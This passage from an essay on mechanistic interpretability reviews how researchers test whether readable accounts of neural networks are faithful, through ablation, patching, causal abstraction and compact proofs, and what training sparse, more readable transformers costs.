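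Decomposing the weights into simple pieces looks better suited to finding a program, because the same pieces are available on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues have used their decomposition to trace how a small language model gets from its input to its output, but only on a few prompts. A connection's strength on one prompt can be misleading about other prompts. For instance, when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its inputs makes almost no difference. The researchers write that measuring connections across all inputs would first require a better account of how the pieces affect each other nonlinearly.

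## How can one tell whether a readable account is true to the network?

A neat account of a machine can be wrong even when it rests on accurate measurements. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They studied the chip while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A simulator gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, so their record was as complete as the one researchers can make of a neural network.

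In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which different programs use in different ways, but a researcher could have wrongly concluded from these results that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

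Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. When they reduced the chip's activity to a few components, some matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Those matches were real, but nobody could learn from them that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

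The experiment was a slightly unfair test of the methods, because a game uses many parts of a processor at once. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and interpretability researchers can often create similar conditions. The result also doesn't support Dai. The 6502 is an orderly machine designed by a small team, and the methods still didn't recover its design, so failing to find order in a neural network is weak evidence that there is none.

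*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the system into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Filan's test was to replace the network with the pseudocode. Few accounts of language models are complete enough for that, and researchers mostly rely on weaker tests.

### Switching parts off and swapping their values

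Ablation is the least demanding of these tests. If an account is right, ablating the parts it mentions should destroy the behaviour, and ablating the rest should not. But researchers have to choose what to put in place of a part's normal output, and each choice rests on an assumption:

- Setting the output to zero assumes that zero is neutral. If a neuron outputs about 5 on every input and later neurons rely on that constant, zeroing it will break the network, although the neuron carries no information about the input.
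- Setting it to its average keeps such constants, but the network may never produce the average itself. The network that added by rotation placed its numbers around a circle, and the average of those points is near the centre, which doesn't stand for any number.
- Resample ablation uses the part's output on another input, chosen at random. This value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong input and can mislead later parts.

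The choice can therefore change how important a part appears. Whichever method is used, a part can look unimportant because other parts take over its function, as the backup name mover heads did in GPT-2 Small.

To find out what information a part of the network carries, researchers can replace its output with the output it produced on another, deliberately chosen input. This is called activation patching. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), they save one part's output when the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where a landmark is, though it might carry the landmark's identity rather than its city.

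Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses swaps to test a whole account at once. For each part of the network, the researcher writes down which inputs should be equivalent. A program then replaces each part's output with the output that part produces on a random equivalent input. If the account is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

### Causal abstraction

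Causal scrubbing changes the network in ways that shouldn't matter if the pseudocode is right, and checks that its behavior stays the same. Causal abstraction also requires that changes that should matter have exactly the effect implied by the pseudocode. Under the full definition, every intervention on the pseudocode must correspond to an intervention on the network with the same result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good small example. A network receives four items, a, b, c and d, and should answer "yes" if both pairs (a, b and c, d) match or if neither does. It might follow this program:

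left = (a == b)
right = (c == d)
answer = (left == right)

Or it might store the first item and do everything else in one step:

first = a
answer = ((first == b) == (c == d))

The two programs give the same answer to every input, so no test of ordinary behaviour can tell them apart, but an intervention can. Suppose a group of neurons holds either "left" or "first". A researcher could then run the network on *cat, cat, dog, owl* while setting those neurons to the values they had on another input.

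| Values taken from | Answer if the neurons hold "left" | Answer if they hold "first" |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | No | No |
| *fox, fox, hen, pig* | No | Yes |
| *fox, hen, pig, pig* | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, "left" is true for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. But if the neurons hold the first item, the network compares *fox* with *cat*, neither pair matches, and it answers "yes". The swap in the third row tests whether changing "left" from true to false also changes the answer. Causal scrubbing for the first program would include the swap in the second row but not the one in the third. Researchers repeat such swaps on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's.

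A variable need not occupy its own neurons. Researchers can use a reversible function φ to rewrite the activations h in new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

Each variable has to be a group of neurons if φ leaves the activations unchanged, but it can be one or more directions if φ is a rotation. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize the accuracy, so it can select any φ that produces the right answers, even if the network doesn't normally use the variable found this way.

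### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input. The first hidden unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third determines the output.

We can also run the network on 3 and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. That matches the output for 5, but only because the first unit differed between the runs and the patch passed half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive. The match is therefore not good evidence that the direction stores the input.

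The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that steers the name-mover heads away from one of two names. They first searched an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Patching a single direction within it, found by distributed alignment search, reduced that preference by 46.7%. It would be odd if one direction carried a signal that the whole layer didn't.

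They then removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, and the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and removing its inactive component still left a reduction of 127.5%. The check takes little work, and researchers can use it whenever they know which directions later layers ignore.

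Whether the illusion matters depends on what the account is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports one reply to Makelov and colleagues, which is that such a direction still lets researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the goal is to change the model's answers. But a developer who wants to know whether a model contains a subroutine for deception needs to find the route the model normally uses, and a patch that creates a new route doesn't reveal that route.

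### Many accounts of one network

Even without such tricks, the usual tests can accept several incompatible accounts of the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to do this with simpler operations, for example:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

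Researchers tested every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when everything else was removed. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently labeled as logic operations in 536 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 accounts. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

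As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest account did not single out one explanation either.

These counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference a developer might not care about. The task also has only four basic inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. The number of accounts fell when they trained networks to compute several logic operations at once, at least up to four operations. A language model does far more than four things, and fewer accounts can fit many of them at once. But researchers usually test an account on one narrow behaviour, which loses much of that advantage.

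The circuit test is also weak, because it shows that a group of neurons could perform the task alone, but the network may not rely on that group. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from causal abstraction, under which an account must cover all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. Attribution graphs visibly fail that standard, since their error nodes mark what the features can't explain.

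### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on φ, causal abstraction hardly rules out anything. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. For every layer, some setting of its activations would produce each possible output.
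4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Some φ then gives a perfect match on every swap that uses values from real inputs, because φ can do the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activations identify the input, φ can calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and put it in the right coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can pick activations that make the network give the required answer. Similarly, if a secret code uses a key as long as the message, then for any two messages of that length, some key turns one into the other, so a reader learns nothing from the decoded text without knowing that the key is right.

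Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the matching task, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a small reversible network as φ. With rotations, the match was much worse in the last of the studied network's three layers, which could suggest where that network stores its variables. But the match was nearly perfect in every layer when φ was the reversible network. Even in untrained networks, this φ reached over 80%.

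They repeated the test on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

Several restrictions make the test meaningful again. The easiest safeguard is testing on new inputs, and no one should accept an account without it. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on names that weren't used to train it, accuracy was low, so φ had partly memorised the training names. Limiting φ to rotations also helps. In the largest language model they tested, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved along with the model's own ability. But this limit assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, and there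 is growing evidence that it doesn't always. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations in this case but admit that they can't justify the choice formally.

Comparison with a random network is useful whatever form φ takes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend it as a routine check because readability scores for sparse autoencoder features often did not distinguish trained models from random ones. The scores did respond to patterns in the text, since the descriptions scored near chance when the team ran the trained model with each occurrence of a token replaced by new random numbers.

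A further safeguard would be to count φ as part of the account. If the pseudocode has three lines but φ is a large network, the three lines explain very little on their own, and a reader who wants to understand the original network has to understand φ as well.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an account's length and faithfulness together. They use the account to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy, then measure how short the proof is and how high an accuracy it establishes.

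One study used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Testing a model on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

In the trained networks, the head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Someone who knows this can shorten the proof, for example by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers and proving that the network does no worse on any other input than on some of these. But the proof must hold for the network as it is, including anything the account leaves out. Gross and colleagues therefore assume that the unexplained parts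 take whatever values do the most damage, which amounts to a worst-case ablation.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check fewer combinations, using more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation and the direct path around it | 2 million | 61.0% |

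The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, even small reductions in length lower the bound much more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. They also found signs that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful account gives a better bound, so an account that is short because it is wrong would give a worse one.

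Ordinary tests made the readable account look much better. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by that test the part is irrelevant. A proof must still account for even tiny leftover effects, because nobody has shown that they never combine to change an answer.

This is the main obstacle to extending the method. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and 20 unexplained parts can each move the lead by up to 1 point. If they push in random directions, they will typically move it by less than 5 in total, but if they all push against the right answer, they can move it by 20, enough to make the answer wrong. Unless we know how the parts combine, a proof has to allow for the second case. In a deeper network, the errors from one layer also pass into the next. Gross and colleagues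 call these compounding structureless errors, and in their most extreme examples the guaranteed accuracy fell to about three in a million, far below the one in 64 expected from guessing.

Errors in an account accumulate even when nobody assumes the worst. Suppose it consists of 500 descriptions, each correct with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all are correct is

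0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. On average five are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. To have even a 50% chance that all 500 are right, each would need to be about 99.86% reliable. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same model often writes all the descriptions and may repeat its mistakes. For a general picture of the network, five wrong descriptions may not matter much. For a guarantee that it contains no dangerous subroutine, one could be enough.

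Proofs can also help settle disagreements between accounts. Two groups had given different explanations of the networks that combine permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe those explanations as mutually inconsistent. In 2024, Wu and colleagues developed a more complete account and turned it into proofs that guaranteed high accuracy for many of the networks. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. The earlier accounts might have been incomplete rather than false, but a developer would still have a reason to prefer the new one.

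Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, partly because such proofs account for both accuracy and simplicity. Their use is limited, though, because they require a formal statement to prove. That statement is easy to write for a network that returns the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deceiving a user.

### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

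GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so nobody can find the best circuit by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable, meaning that no known method solves them for every network in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Some versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Méloux and colleagues take these results as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

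However, these results are about the worst case. Sudoku is also intractable in this sense if the grid can be any size, yet people solve the ones in newspapers. A proof that a problem is hard can rely on networks specially constructed to encode a difficult puzzle, and ordinary training may rarely produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

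Researchers can often find a useful circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, without finding the smallest one or proving that it is complete. The hardness results make it unlikely that a general method could prove completeness for every network. But a circuit can be very hard to find and still be easy to read, so these results don't show that trained networks are tangled.

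## Can training be made to produce readable networks, and what does it cost?

Dai doubted that anyone could train for capability and understandability together, partly because measuring understandability takes people's time and partly because readable networks would perform worse. Researchers have mostly avoided the first problem as Filan had hoped, by rewarding or requiring something a computer can count, such as a small number of connections, but the loss of performance has been harder to avoid.

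### Early attempts

One early method, which Filan cited in his 2020 essay, penalises networks that a small decision tree can't imitate. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes how Mike Wu and colleagues fitted a decision tree to a network's answers and measured the average number of yes-or-no tests the tree needs to reach a decision. The penalty grows with this average. Because the average doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Wu's team therefore trained a second network to estimate it, which nearly doubled the training time.

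A commenter on the essay noted that the tree and the network disagreed in 10–15% of cases, and asked what a developer should do if something went wrong in one of those cases. The penalty also has a limitation: it depends only on the network's answers, so a network could satisfy it and still be badly tangled inside.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the neurons instead. In their design, called SoLU, the neurons of a layer compete. If xᵢ is the total that neuron i receives, its output is

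xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a SoLU model, four neurons with totals of 4, 1, 1 and 1 would output about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so a strong neuron reduces the others nearly to zero. This penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons. People who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

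On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the neurons restored the lost performance, but the team later suspected that it did so partly by bringing back superposition. When no neuron is strongly active, normalisation amplifies the weak activations, which can carry features that don't line up with any neuron. Some features may therefore have become easier to read while others became harder, and someone who looked only at the neurons' outputs could miss the harder ones. The changes to InceptionV1 are more encouraging because they apparently improved both performance and readability, although their designers were aiming only at performance.

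In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen constrained transformers so that, after training, a program could translate them into code resembling RASP. Huang and colleagues' decompiler works on ordinary transformers but sometimes finds nothing readable. A network built to be translatable always yields code, but it can learn only what its constraints allow.

### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. A neuron in an ordinary network of the width they typically used reads from all 2,048 dimensions of the residual stream, but a neuron in a weight-sparse network has only a few connections. This makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

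Training works like this:

1. The program adjusts all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, it keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.
3. It repeats both steps. At first it keeps every weight, and over the first half of training it gradually lowers the number it keeps.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end of training. The team also limited the activations, but much less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at once.

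The models learned to predict Python code written by other language models, including a large share of especially simple, repetitive programs. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it must choose a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. In another, it must choose whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

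To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attached a switch to every node, meaning each neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A switched-off node stays at its average value. They then trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

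The resulting circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network did not compensate as the backup name movers had in GPT-2 Small. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. This goes against Dai's expectation in one respect, since a developer willing to train a larger network can improve capability and readability together.

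### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues' diagram shows all of them. It amounts to three lines:

is_quote = 1 if this token opens a string, otherwise 0
kind = positive for a double quotation mark, negative for a single one
at the end of the string, output the mark given by kind where is_quote is 1

In this circuit, two neurons in the first MLP layer behave like a program's variables, computing "is_quote" and "kind" for each token. Later, an attention head attends to the token where the first neuron is active and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

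Those parts are also fairly isolated. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. But when they checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some had exactly one meaning.

A circuit for tracking a variable's type is less tidy but still partly readable. Given a line such as "current = set()", one attention head copies the name "current" to the token for the set. When the name appears again, a second head finds the token it was copied to and retrieves the type. Together, the two heads work like a lookup table with the name as the key.

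### A predicted mistake

The bracket counter determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Some made-up numbers show what should go wrong:

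| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the model, and both worked. Long lists caused errors even in the unpruned model, and in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same averaging method, but they could also make the same mistake for a different reason.

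This is among the best evidence that a readable account can be useful. The team used the description to predict errors on new kinds of input, then found that the whole network made them. Filan also wanted pseudocode so that developers could find a fault without waiting for it to cause a failure.

The parts of this circuit are much less isolated, though. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left another 59 channels and neurons out of the description, and these have 1,217 more connections. The researchers also removed some parts they judged redundant and scaled up others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task. A programmer could write the task in one line, yet interactions have started to multiply even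 in a network built to have few of them.

### Circuits that pruning creates

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and the result was mixed on the third. The circuits looked readable, but some did not accurately reflect how the models worked.

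In one test, Drori used pruning to search for a circuit that outputs "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A well-trained language model wouldn't do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for the normal task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Pruning can therefore produce a small circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

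Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A model can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work when one name is male and the other female, as in every sentence used for pruning. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was still right about 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 attempts reached the target error. Many of those 77 circuits used the opposite-gender rule and gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender.

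Switching off most of a network changes what the remaining parts do. Drori found nodes whose activity meant one thing in the whole model and something else after pruning. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition explained that, with enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove ones whose effects cancel out to produce the right answer. They recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights.

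Drori criticizes the pruning, not the sparse training. The criticism also doesn't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. The bracket counter has better support than most circuits, since predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. But Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and the sixteenfold reduction depends on circuits found by pruning.

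### The price

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model cost $10 million to train, the sparse one would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and it would also cost more to use. If the budget were fixed instead, the sparse model would have a higher error. Under the scaling law from Shah and Filan's discussion, in which error falls as C^(−0.05) with computation C, the error would be about 26% higher for a 100-fold loss of computation and about 41% higher for a 1,000-fold loss.

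Part of the problem is that graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On the H100, a chip widely used for AI, the units that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but argue that even a purpose-built chip could not make these networks as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra space to route each weight separately. They consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way.

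Gao and colleagues could not keep their networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, which is the kind of conflict Dai expected. People also have to interpret the circuits by hand. The team spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which it had picked because they looked simple.

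The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum announcement of the work (2025), asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper gives no firm answer. It suggests that AI systems may have to help read the networks, and it leaves open the possibility, close to Dai's guess, that more capable models perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

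### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody is likely to deploy weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues would like to use them to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a pair of translators, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer. One translator converts dense activations into sparse ones and the other converts them back. Besides predicting code, training has three aims:

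- Each translator should reproduce the other model's activations.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the predictions should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

If this worked perfectly, a developer could read the sparse model instead of the dense one. So far the team has tested it on two behaviours of one four-layer dense model. In the first test, they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a variable that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those starting with "while". This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but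 the effect was weaker.

These tests show that a readable variable in one network can correspond to something that influences the other. To read one network as the other's pseudocode, a developer would also need the two to connect their variables in the same way, and the tests don't show that. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their more modest proposal is to train a bridged model only on a narrow set of texts that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal.

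### Can anyone say what a single weight does?

The circuits explain a few chosen tasks, and a weight may also do things that those tasks don't reveal. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from the weights instead. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote about 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions of those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

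To score a function, they removed the weight, restored it only on the tokens where the function applied, and measured how much of the added error this repaired. They then did the same for all the other tokens. Suppose removing the weight raises the error by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function applies repairs 0.0008 and restoring it elsewhere repairs 0.0002, the function accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. A function needed at least 75% to pass. It also could not apply to more than half of all tokens, because a function that applied to every token would score 100% without explaining where the weight matters.

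They chose the best function on one sample of text and tested it on others. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
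| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model seems less than twice as readable as the dense one without the stricter test, but its reliable rate under that test is about six times as high. Much of the dense model's apparent readability depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

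The dense models may still be more readable than these figures suggest. A dense network spreads its work over many more weights, so each weight has a smaller effect that is harder to describe, and few researchers expected single weights to be the right unit for reading a dense network. The test shows that forcing weights to zero makes single weights more meaningful, but it doesn't compare the networks when each is divided into the units that suit it best.

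Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. Among weights with large effects, about three quarters failed. Some of these weights may have clear roles that the functions were too limited to express. Most functions checked only a single token, even the longer ones rarely checked more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none could test whether a phrase refers to a person. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the sparse models always did better.

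A passing function shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Labelling the neuron "detects numbers" would have been correct but would not have explained how it detects them.

### Larger models and sparser neurons

Yan and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small to compare with their own method of splitting a dense model's weights. About 27 million of its weights, or about a third, were nonzero, rather than one in 1,000, and the team didn't limit the activations. On two of four tasks, its circuits were about as good as those from their method. On the other two, including the one about Mary and John, removing the supposed circuit hardly hurt the model or even helped it. This is evidence that mild sparsity isn't enough, but weaker evidence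 that strict sparsity fails at this size. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

Another option is to leave the connections alone and limit how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a value for any token. Like SoLU, this suppresses less active neurons, but it sets their outputs to exactly zero, so no weak activations remain for a later step to amplify.

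A language model described 100 of the neurons and then used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would fire on new passages. Its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction error and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement therefore came mainly from the limit on activity rather than from the extra neurons.

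The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. They include neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", one for a character's hunger, and several that make words such as "eat" more likely. Removing them left about a fifth of the probability, so other neurons can partly produce the prediction without them. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons met the same standard. These circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't show how attention moves information between words.

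The cost was much lower than for weight sparsity. The dense model with the same error had 1,024 neurons per layer, so readability required eight times as many. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers and K is the number of neurons that may be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same error. Mixture-of-experts models already have very wide layers of which they use only a part, so this might be affordable. But nobody should extrapolate with much confidence from five layers and children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond what models of this size can represent.

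They also ran the process in reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. Each dense neuron took over work from about 150 sparse ones. One handled words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This is how superposition should look, and it suggests why a readable layer needs more neurons, since a dense layer is smaller partly because its neurons share jobs. It doesn't refute Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons have orderly meanings, because this dense layer had to copy a wider one, and a layer trained from the start might be organised differently.

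### Separately trained modules

Dai's alternative was to build a system from modules that developers train separately, then read the small ones that matter most for safety. Each module would have its own target, so its developers would at least know what it was for. Filan feared that this approach would need a huge number of modules and that errors would cascade. If 50 modules work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, the chain is right only about 36% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the result.

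Developers can reduce this problem by joining the modules and tuning them together, which Karpathy counts as one of the strengths of neural networks. Later modules can then learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. But tuning rewards only the final score, so a module trained to detect pedestrians may begin to pass on other useful information in its output. Its developers could then no longer be sure what it does, even though its name and place in the diagram would be the same.

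Dividing a network into compartments doesn't by itself give each one a job that people can name. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, training determines what each expert does and which tokens it receives. Korznikov and colleagues point out that these designs aim to save computation and that the units inside the experts remain polysemantic. Filan and colleagues set up ten groups of neurons before training, and the groups became more separate, but nobody knew what they were for.

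A part of a network is easier to understand when its wiring limits what it can do. Gao and colleagues' sparse models include one such part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current one. The table has about four million entries, but one sentence describes it because it can store only which tokens tend to follow which. It improved the models' predictions and meant the sparse weights didn't have to store common pairs. It was easy to combine with the rest of the model because its scores are added at the end. Few of the jobs in a general system are likely to be this simple.

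One compromise is to make only part of a network readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse story model as a sparse core joined to a dense output stage, a design that sacrifices less performance than making everything sparse. This resembles Dai's idea of reading only the parts that matter for safety, except that the readable and unreadable parts are trained together. A developer would need a way to keep the important computation in the readable core, because training for the final score would shift work to the dense part wherever that part did it better.

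## How long would the full description be, and who could read it?

In 2023, GPT-4 described one GPT-2 neuron with the words "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. If every neuron in GPT-2 XL had a correct 15-word description, the 307,200 descriptions would total about 4.6 million words, roughly eight times the length of *War and Peace*. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 307 hours, or two months of full-time work.

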